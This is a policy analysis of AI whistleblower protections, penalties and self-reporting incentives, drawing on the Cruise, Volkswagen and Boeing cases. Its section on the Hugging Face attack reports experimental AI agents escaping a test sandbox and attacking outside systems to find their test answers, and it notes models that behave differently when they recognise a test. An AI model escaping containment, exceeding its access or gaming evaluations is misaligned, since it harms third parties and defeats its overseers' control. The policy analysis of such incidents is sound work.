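California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to the government or to a manager. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the general law now also protects any employee who reports such a statement to the government. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counts this as a major success of the act.

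SB 53 gives much weaker protection to reports of dangers that break no law. It protects these reports only when they come from a "covered employee", which FindLaw's copy of the statute defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people on the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. An engineer who discovers a danger outside their own job can't know in advance which reading a court will choose. The state could help by announcing that it reads the definition broadly, which Ganz and Koch favor in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*.

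An earlier draft of the bill also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the legislature narrowed this group in late amendments. This was a serious loss, because developers often use contractors for red-teaming. If four of the ten people who know about the 40 are contractors and stay silent because they aren't protected, the chance of at least one report falls from 40 percent to about 26 percent.

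A covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, nor would a cyberattack of any size that a person directed the model to carry out.

Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. To be protected under SB 53, that employee would have needed good grounds to expect a catastrophe, which few people could honestly claim to have. The law that protects federal employees requires only a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", a standard courts have applied for decades. AI legislation should use the same standard.

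The "reasonable cause to believe" test is sensible because it protects an employee who turns out to be wrong. But SB 53 sets a lower standard, good faith, for using a company's internal reporting channel. An employee could therefore use the channel properly, on a sincere but poorly supported suspicion, and have no claim under the act if the company identified and fired them.

### Where a report can go

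The employee provisions, as published by FindLaw, protect reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, and other covered employees with authority to investigate. "Federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The provisions don't list the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' own incident reports, although employees can report legal violations to it under the general law.

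SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or the public, such as the warnings that OpenAI's former employees wanted to give. An exit agreement that banned public criticism but allowed reports to the Attorney General would probably be lawful under the act's whistleblower provisions.

Large frontier developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send each employee who files one a monthly update on the investigation. They must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in the report. This gives the board a chance to learn what managers might not pass on. An anonymous employee could still be identified, however, because only a handful of people may know about a given test, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid the company from looking for the source.

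SB 53 doesn't require the Attorney General to keep employees' reports anonymous or confidential, and LawAI finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to act if a reported danger doesn't involve a violation of the law. Promising confidentiality in the statute would help, as would sending these reports to an office with technical staff.

Employees also need to know their rights. SB 53 requires developers to post a notice or send one every year, but a notice is easy to ignore. One insider surveyed by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises AI company insiders, reported not knowing the company's procedures and feeling uncomfortable asking about them. In the survey's preliminary results, very few insiders trusted the government to act on reports quickly and knowledgeably. The group suggests making companies prove that their training works, for example by showing that 90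 percent of a random sample of staff can answer 80 percent of questions about their options.

### Retaliation and rewards

An employee can sue a developer under SB 53 for punishing them over a report. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the company's decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This helps the employee considerably, because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and it must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from reporting.

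This shift in the burden of proof could decide the January dispute, but the fired executive would first have to show that the complaints qualified for protection. Child-safety concerns are unlikely to meet the catastrophic-risk standard, so the complaints would probably have to involve a suspected violation of a law.

The penalties for retaliation are weak. California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large frontier developer. A private suit may cost the company much more, but *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, in Tech Policy Press, objects that the act doesn't provide for compensatory or punitive damages, so employees may have to litigate over what they can recover.

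Equity gives companies further leverage over employees. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and staff often have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. Sayidali and colleagues fear that a court might treat the loss of such shares as too speculative to count as retaliation. Naming the cancellation of equity as retaliation in the statute would remove this doubt.

SB 53 does not provide rewards for whistleblowers. The SEC pays them between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. At those rates, a whistleblower would receive $100,000 to $300,000 from SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. Rewards would therefore give well-paid researchers little incentive to report unless the fines were much higher or the money came from elsewhere. An employee who reports to the SEC that a developer misled its investors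 may already qualify for a reward.

### Other states, Europe and Congress

| Law | Who may report | Dangers that break no law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 and general law | Employees | Only covered employees, and only catastrophic risks | In force |
| New York, general law | Employees and contractors | Protected, with no catastrophic threshold | In force |
| Illinois, general law | Employees | Protected, if substantial and specific | In force; SB 315 adds channels from January 2027 |
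| European Union | Workers, contractors and others | Not protected as such | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Federal bill | Employees and contractors | Protected, if substantial and specific | Pending |

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's, so a contractor who reports a danger that breaks no law may be better protected in New York than in California.

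Illinois's act and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes Illinois's requirements as going beyond California's. Illinois also lets employees use the Attorney General's workplace hotline, and California has a similar one. Unlike SB 53, the Illinois act rules out private suits, as Wilson Sonsini notes, so an employee there would probably have to sue under the general law.

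In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office opened an online tool through which anyone can anonymously report suspected violations of the AI Act. The EU's whistleblower directive now protects people who make such reports from retaliation. It also protects their relatives, which LawAI considers important in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI. In some cases, such as imminent danger, it protects people who go public. The directive applies only to legal violations, but the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may be a violation. European law would probably be of little help to an employee fired in California.

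The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill several gaps in California's protections. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with bipartisan support in May 2025. It would protect employees who tell Congress, federal agencies or their superiors about substantial and specific dangers. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay. The bill would make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers, but it wouldn't punish companies for imposing them. It also offers no rewards, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn that the bill may not cover evaluators under contract to test models, or employees who report violations of state AI law. The second omission would be serious,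 because the duty not to mislead the public about catastrophic risk is in state law.

The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill on December 8. The amendment will protect employees only if it is in the version that becomes law.

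### Leaks and mistaken reports

The most serious objection to broad protection is that it could expose secrets. LawAI points out that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could get a competitor's model weights by hiring away one of its employees. A public report about a dangerous capability could also help someone reproduce it.

Both problems are much smaller if employees report to the government in confidence. Since 2016, federal law has let people disclose trade secrets confidentially to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity doesn't cover reports of dangers that are legal, so a new statute should protect those too. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) recommends a secure government channel, which would also reassure employees that someone will use what they report.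 But if officials ignore a confidential warning, the employee has no protected way to tell anyone else.

Mistaken reports are likely because an employee may know only some of the facts. A tester might accuse the company of hiding the 40, unaware that another department had already reported it. An official with access to the filing could resolve this in minutes. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to tell their staff what they have reported, because that prevents unnecessary complaints. A drafter can deny protection to people who knowingly make false reports, but protecting employees only if they are right would stop most honest ones from reporting.

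Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* raises a different objection in its title. Employees can't replace inspections, because they report only what they happen to see and dare to pass on. But they can tell inspectors where to look, for example by telling them which log to request.

No report under SB 53's employee provisions appears to have become public in 2026. This is weak evidence of how many employees have made one, because both the state and the companies have reasons to keep such reports private. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymized, aggregated information each year about the reports the office has reviewed from covered employees. A low number of reports could mean either that companies are behaving well or that their employees are afraid to report, and surveys of staff would help distinguish the two.

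## What has followed when companies misled authorities or were accused of it

In October 2023, more than 100 employees of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, knew that one of its driverless cars had dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. If each of 100 people had an independent 5 percent chance of telling the authorities, as in section 7, the chance that at least one would tell them was over 99 percent. Yet two California agencies spoke to Cruise the day after the accident without learning of the dragging, and one of them eventually heard about it from another agency. Colleagues don't decide independently, and Cruise's employees had only hours before the first meetings.

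### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, a human driver hit the woman and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car started to pull over with her still underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to about 7 miles an hour, and she was badly hurt.

The other driver caused the first collision, but the dragging came from a flaw in Cruise's software. Early news reports blamed the robotaxi for the whole crash, and Cruise's managers, eager to correct them, showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging.

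Cruise's staff planned to play the full video for officials and rely on it to show what happened. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that a poor internet connection kept some officials from seeing the video clearly or in full, and that the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency.

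California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise had shown it footage only up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had played the whole video. After hearing about the dragging from another agency, the DMV asked for the full footage and received it on October 13. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, received it on October 19.

| Date | Authority | Sanction | Reason |
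|---|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits | Unsafe vehicles, and misrepresentation of their safety |
| October 24, 2023 | Public Utilities Commission | Suspended its permits for driverless passenger service | The DMV's suspension |
| June 2024 | Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the dragging |
| September 30, 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million, and at least two years of extra reporting | Incomplete crash reports |
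| November 14, 2024 | US Justice Department | $500,000, and three years under a deferred prosecution agreement | A false report to a federal investigation |

In January 2024, Cruise published Quinn Emanuel's findings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to deceive them. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. Officials should therefore be wary of treating an inquiry as conclusive when the company under investigation commissioned it, even if it is as critical as this one.

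### Did the crash or the omission end Cruise?

The three fines, all for the omission, total $2,112,500. That was trivial for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, but the DMV cited both the crash and the omission, so their effects are hard to separate.

A less serious crash two months earlier gives some idea of how the DMV responded when it had no complaint about Cruise's honesty. In August 2023 a Cruise car collided with a fire truck in San Francisco, and a passenger was hurt. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation but let the service continue. Arizona, however, suspended Uber's self-driving tests in 2018, about a week after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, though it did not accuse Uber of hiding anything. The October crash was bad enough that Cruise might have lost its permits for a while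 even if it had told officials everything that night.

The omission probably made the suspension much harder to reverse. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in November 2023 to fix the software, but that couldn't resolve the DMV's doubts about the company's reports. Cruise's chief executive resigned that month, and in December the company dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. It later resumed supervised driving in some cities, but it never regained its California driverless permits.

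General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. The omission contributed to that decision by keeping Cruise off the road while its competitor Waymo expanded. But the service was already losing billions of dollars before the crash, so the misleading report doesn't account for the whole $10 billion.

Cruise's fine (F in section 2) was about $2 million, and its other losses (L) were perhaps hundreds of times larger. Its managers seem to have thought mainly about the next day's headlines. A penalty deters people only if they have it in mind when they decide what to say, and Cruise's managers had to decide within hours.

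### Volkswagen and Boeing

Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States as clean, but it could not meet the limits on nitrogen oxides at the cost and performance it wanted. From the 2009 model year, it installed software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the excess emissions in 2014 by testing three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. Two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, and confessed in September 2015 only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017 and paid $4.3 billion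 in criminal and civil penalties, and the scandal cost it more than €30 billion in all. Two of its employees went to prison in the United States.

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the 737 MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. In 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX learned that MCAS, a system that could push the plane's nose down by itself, worked at much lower speeds than he had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing did not correct the statement, and the FAA group that set training requirements left MCAS out of its report. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA group learned the truth after the first crash, and investigators later obtained the pilot's internal messages. In 2021,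 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $243.6 million criminal fine. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines. Regulators had grounded the plane for 20 months, at a direct cost to Boeing of about $20 billion. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot in 2022.

All three companies lost much more through recalls, groundings and lost business than through fines. But they all got caught, so officials can't tell from them how often false reports succeed. A manager who believes that most do could know about these cases and still decide to lie.

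The authorities found out in ways that match the checks in section 6. Only the Volkswagen fraud was exposed by an independent test, which worked because the researchers changed the conditions. Repeating the official test would have kept confirming the false result. AI models that behave differently when they recognize a test raise a similar problem, though in that case the developer may be deceived too.

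### The attack on Hugging Face

The most important open case concerns OpenAI. In July 2026, it was testing the hacking abilities of experimental agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents broke out of a test environment meant to isolate them from the internet. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, for roughly two and a half days. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

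Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to their cybersecurity test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets on the platform. It also quotes OpenAI as saying that the incident "did not affect customer data". OpenAI presumably meant its own customers, in which case both companies may be right. But an official who read only OpenAI's statement could easily have concluded that no company's customers were affected.

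In August, OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning (Lecher, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. The state served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026).

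### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains three kinds of accusation, two of which concern what OpenAI told others. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The first accusation, which does not depend on anything OpenAI said about safety, is that it tested dangerous models carelessly. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards from experimental models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. Bonta also alleges that the agents reached other targets, including foreign government databases of health information and critical systems inside OpenAI.

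The second claim is that OpenAI misled the public. It allegedly said it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, in environments that could contain the models. Bonta calls these statements misleading and says that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. The claim concerns safety practices, so the test in section 4 applies. A court would need the exact wording and date of each statement, and the logs showing who was watching the models that week. OpenAI's admission that it learned of the attack from the victim is strong evidence that oversight was not constant, although a company can watch constantly and still miss something.

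The third accusation is that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. Bonta says that it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint's phrase "self-serving blog posts". Less than seven weeks passed between the September subpoena and the lawsuit, a short time to collect and review a large company's records. The accusation would look weaker if OpenAI had asked for more time and was handing over documents steadily, but a lack of time would not excuse an outright refusal to describe incidents that it knew about.

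### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The alleged gap is between what OpenAI told investigators and what it told the public, so this is not an accusation that OpenAI hid the other incidents from the government.

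Investigators have a count of the incidents but, Bonta alleges, not full details of each one. The details matter because 80 brief escapes that harmed nobody would call for a different response from several more attacks on the scale of July's.

Whether the public figure was misleading depends on facts that neither side has settled in public:

- How did OpenAI describe the 27? If it presented them as a complete list, the statement was false unless it knew of no others. If it called them examples, the statement may have been fair.
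- When did it find the rest? A company that discovers 53 more incidents after publishing its list has made an honest error, but should then correct the list.
- Did it count the same thing both times? Investigators may have asked for every loss of control, however brief, while OpenAI may have published only those that affected someone outside the company.

OpenAI may also have had a good reason to delay disclosing some incidents, for instance if a victim had not yet fixed the flaw that the agents used. But it could have said that it knew of other incidents and would describe them later. That would have protected the victims without giving readers a false total.

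OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, and pointed to its published technical reports and the independent ones. Pusateri said that OpenAI had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. The statement, as quoted by Boone and The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), does not explain the two figures.

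Pusateri also objected that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory has found. He has some support from METR, which told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If OpenAI's precautions were normal for the industry, his objection is a reasonable answer to the claim that it tested its models carelessly. The objection does little to answer the claim that OpenAI misled people, because that depends on what OpenAI said about its own tests.

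### The law behind the suit

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, meaning interference with a right that the whole community shares. Neither the title page nor the opening allegations mention SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. The case could still involve SB 53, since violating it can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But the state did not present this as a case about SB 53, unlike the Midas Project in the complaints described in section 4.

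The older laws have practical advantages for the state. SB 53's ban on false statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with a safety framework, and its good-faith exception would give OpenAI a defense. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or a catastrophe, none of which happened at Hugging Face. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can show fraud by proving that a business practice was likely to deceive the public.

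Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its testing, return any money it obtained improperly and give up the profits from the alleged violations. The state is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents against each defendant, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. The amount OpenAI risks therefore depends much more on how many deceptive statements a court counts than on how many times its agents escaped.

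Even so, a court order on testing would probably affect OpenAI more than the money, since it could delay every new model.

### Other suits and inquiries

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, before the attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of suppressing internal safety warnings and falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Four of the ten counts allege deceptive and unfair trade practices, and one alleges fraudulent misrepresentation, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. The others concern negligence, product liability and public nuisance. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to the AP story published in Fortune (2026).

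The suit concerns what OpenAI told users about dangers such as self-harm and violence, not what it told officials about catastrophic risk, but it could still help officials learn about the company's practices. If Florida's lawyers obtain the internal warnings they say exist, a court may make them public, and anyone could then compare them with what OpenAI was telling legislators at the time. Naming Altman personally also makes it harder for a chief executive to leave such statements to the communications department.

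At least eight states were suing OpenAI by the time California did. Boone says their claims are mostly about ChatGPT's behavior, including giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging users to harm themselves or others. The states allege that the chatbot deceives people by pretending to be compassionate, which is different from a company giving a false account of its safety practices. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

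The federal government has acted less publicly. Axios reported on September 30, 2026, that the Federal Trade Commission was conducting an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. The commission has not publicly charged either company in that inquiry. If it accused either of misleading consumers about safety, it would not have to prove that the company intended to mislead them.

After the Hugging Face attack, 15 state attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they demanded that the company preserve all relevant records, protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it can show that such testing is safe. The demand to preserve records may prove the most useful, because a later case about what OpenAI knew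 will depend on logs and messages that a company might otherwise routinely delete.

### Officials who decide on wrong facts

Boeing's case shows most clearly how a false report can lead officials to a bad decision. The FAA group that decided what pilots had to learn left out MCAS because Boeing had told the group the system would hardly ever matter in normal flight. Better information might not have prevented the crashes, since MCAS also had serious design flaws, but the pilots would have had a better chance of recognizing what was happening.

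The Volkswagen fraud led US regulators to approve nearly 600,000 cars that broke the law. In the Cruise case, the effect lasted only three weeks, during which the DMV let the cars keep driving with the flaw that had caused one to drag a pedestrian. No one else is known to have been hurt by that flaw.

The OpenAI case does not yet show this effect. Bonta alleges that missing details are preventing the state from working out what to fix, but has not identified a decision that officials got wrong because they believed OpenAI. Officials can also make factual errors that a company did not cause. Pennsylvania's announcement says OpenAI had "released" the July model, although OpenAI had already explained that the model escaped from an internal test. A reader of that announcement might think the remedy was a stricter check before release, but that would not have stopped an attack during testing.

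### Suspicion of honest companies

One company's lies can make people doubt its competitors. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimated that the Volkswagen emissions scandal reduced the other German carmakers' US sales by about 105,000 vehicles, mainly because buyers trusted them less. BMW was among them, even though its car had done well in the test that exposed Volkswagen. But buyers had some reason to distrust the other carmakers. In 2020 the parent company of Mercedes-Benz agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle US claims that its diesels had hidden emissions software too.

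Regulators may react differently from customers because they can inspect companies one at a time. After Cruise lost its permits, California's Public Utilities Commission delayed Waymo's application to expand, but approved it in March 2024, less than five months after Cruise's suspension.

AI developers are probably more exposed to this suspicion than carmakers, because outsiders have fewer ways to tell an honest laboratory from a dishonest one. Pusateri's defense may add to that suspicion. If every major laboratory has the same problem, as OpenAI says, officials will wonder why the others have reported fewer incidents. Some may have had fewer or looked less hard for them. A laboratory that wants officials to believe a low count will need evidence of how well it monitors its models, such as the detection rates suggested in section 6. No one has yet measured well whether the lawsuit has made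 officials trust other AI developers less.

### Stricter rules

The Volkswagen and Boeing scandals both changed the rules. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would start testing cars in ways they could not predict. The European Union began requiring emissions tests on real roads for new models in 2017, though it had been preparing them before the scandal. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about their aircraft, including systems like MCAS. Each change addressed the way the company had misled officials, but honest carmakers and aircraft manufacturers also had to bear the cost.

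The Cruise case did not lead to stricter federal reporting rules. In June 2025 NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. The longer deadline is partly reasonable, because a company with five days to investigate has less excuse for leaving something out. But the change also shows that exposing an omission does not always lead to stricter rules, particularly when a new administration wants lighter regulation.

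On August 24, 2026, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI was asking the state to toughen a law it had once opposed. Under the third step of the procedure in section 3, this change of position is easy to accept, because OpenAI had alarming new evidence from its own models. It may also have hoped to influence the amendments likely to follow the attack. In either case, the pressure came from the attack, not from the accusation of misleading the public, which Bonta's lawsuit made 12 weeks later.

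## Setting penalties and terms for companies that report themselves

A tougher SB 53 would have to set one penalty for companies that the state catches hiding something and another for companies that come forward first. The current law sets the first penalty very low and leaves out the second.

### What the laws charge

Under SB 53, as Public.Law reproduces it, a large frontier developer can owe a penalty for failing to publish or send a required document, making a banned false or misleading statement, failing to report a critical safety incident, or breaking its own safety framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million. An earlier version of the bill set the limit at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

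New York's law has the same four triggers. Its maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A column in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the new amounts "modest" and reported that the governor had pushed for the cut.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether the provider breaks the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models or misleads the Commission.

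| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $1 billion in revenue | Share of $100 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| New York, later violations | $3 million each | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| European Union | 3% of revenue, or €15 million if higher | 3% | 3% |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, so it took in the equivalent of SB 53's maximum fine about every 90 seconds. The maximum European fine would have been $10.5 billion.

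In section 2's example, where the authorities catch 20 percent of false reports, a fine of $100 million was just enough to make lying cost as much as honesty. That is a hundred times California's limit and ten times the limit that legislators dropped. The European limit reaches $100 million for a company with revenue of about $3.3 billion.

Europe may still rarely fine companies. The European Commission says its AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its enforcement powers if those fail. The office can also restrict a model or order its recall, which would probably worry a developer more than most fines.

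Business groups made the opposite complaint about SB 53. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they called $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error". A court should impose much less than the maximum for such an error, since the penalty depends on severity. But the groups have a point, because a single limit is poorly suited to both paperwork errors and deliberate falsehoods. A drafter could keep a low limit for late or incomplete filings and set the limit for deliberate falsehoods as a share of revenue.

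### A discount for coming forward

Raising the fine won't give companies a reason to confess if those that confess pay as much as those that get caught. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much less violators should pay if they report themselves.

Suppose the authorities catch 20 percent of hidden violations and fine each one $100 million. Hiding a violation then costs an average of 0.2 × $100 million, or $20 million. If a company that reports itself pays slightly less than $20 million, reporting is the cheaper choice. In symbols, with p for the chance of being caught, s for the fine on a hidden violation and r for the charge on a reported one, a company reports if

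r ≤ ps

Cutting the fine by 80 percent changes only what happens after a violation. It doesn't encourage violations, because a company deciding whether to break a rule expects to pay about $20 million with or without the discount. Either way, the company complies if breaking the rule would save it $15 million and breaks the rule if doing so would save it $40 million.

Self-reporting saves the government money because it doesn't have to investigate companies that have confessed. Suppose that four of ten developers have broken a rule, that the government investigates a random 20 percent of those that haven't reported themselves, and that each investigation costs $2 million. If nobody reports, it spends an average of $4 million. If all four violators report, it investigates 20 percent of the other six and spends an average of $2.4 million. It also learns about all four violations instead of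 an average of one in five, in some cases early enough to limit the damage.

Kaplow and Shavell point out that a confession deserves a large reduction in the penalty when the police have little evidence and a small one when they have a lot. If a victim's logs have raised the chance of detection to 70 percent, the charge for a developer that confesses can rise to just under $70 million. A developer should get almost no discount for confessing to an attack that the victim has already traced to it.

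Some companies would not report even under these terms, because they don't know they have broken a rule, underestimate the chance of being caught, or know that their own chance is unusually low. A developer with a 5 percent chance of being caught expects to lose $5 million by hiding a violation, so it won't pay nearly $20 million to confess. A single discount won't persuade the companies that are best at hiding violations, so officials still need the audits and employee reports described in sections 6 and 7.

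SB 53's low limit on fines leaves almost no room for a self-reporting discount. If a company hides a violation that carries a $1 million fine and has a 20 percent chance of being caught, it would pay an average of $200,000 in fines. It could easily spend that much on lawyers while preparing its report.

### Why a pardon may not be enough

Kaplow and Shavell's basic calculation counts only the fine, but a developer also loses customers and staff when the public learns what it did. Suppose those losses cost the company $50 million whether it confesses or is caught. With a 20% chance of being caught and a $100 million fine, hiding the violation costs an average of 0.2 × ($100 million + $50 million), or $30 million. Confessing publicly costs $50 million even with a full pardon, so the company hides the violation.

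If a confidential report cuts the reputational cost to $10 million, the company is better off reporting as long as the fine is below $20 million. The table compares this with other changes.

| Situation | Average cost of hiding | Cost of reporting, before any fine | Reporting pays if the fine is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reputational cost | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
| Public report | $30 million | $50 million | Never pays |
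| Confidential report | $30 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Public report, 40% chance of detection | $60 million | $50 million | $10 million |
| Public report, $300 million fine for hiding | $70 million | $50 million | $20 million |

The last two rows show alternatives to confidentiality. A state that doubled its detection rate or tripled its fine could still get companies to report themselves even if it made the reports public. But detection is hard to improve and legislators have been cutting fines, so confidentiality is the easiest change to make.

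Only companies that report themselves should get confidentiality. If the state also settled quietly with companies it had caught, getting caught would cost them $10 million instead of $50 million, and the average cost of hiding would fall from $30 million to $22 million. The charge for reporting would then have to fall below $12 million. A statute should therefore protect self-reports and require officials to publish the violations they discover.

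### What California and New York keep secret

Both states exempt reports of critical safety incidents from their public-records laws. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also exempts such reports when the state's AI office passes them to another agency.

The calculation above gives one good reason for these exemptions, since a developer will report more readily if its customers won't soon read about it. The laws also reflect worries about security and trade secrets. California officials must "strongly consider" the risks to both before sharing a report, even with the legislature.

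The public gets only a yearly summary, in which incident information must be anonymized and aggregated. California must produce one from January 1, 2027, and New York from January 1, 2028. With so few large developers, a summary might include little more than the number of incidents the state reviewed. A hospital choosing between two companies' models could not learn which company had lost control of a model. Outside researchers could not look for a common cause, and voters could not judge whether officials had responded well. The incident-reporting provisions also don't require a developer to tell the people it harmed, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, may.

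The state could give the public some of this back by publishing each report, with the company's name, a year after the company fixed the problem. If that raised the reputational cost of reporting from $10 million to $25 million, companies would still report as long as the fine was below $5 million.

### Deadlines

California gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, also had a 72-hour deadline, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

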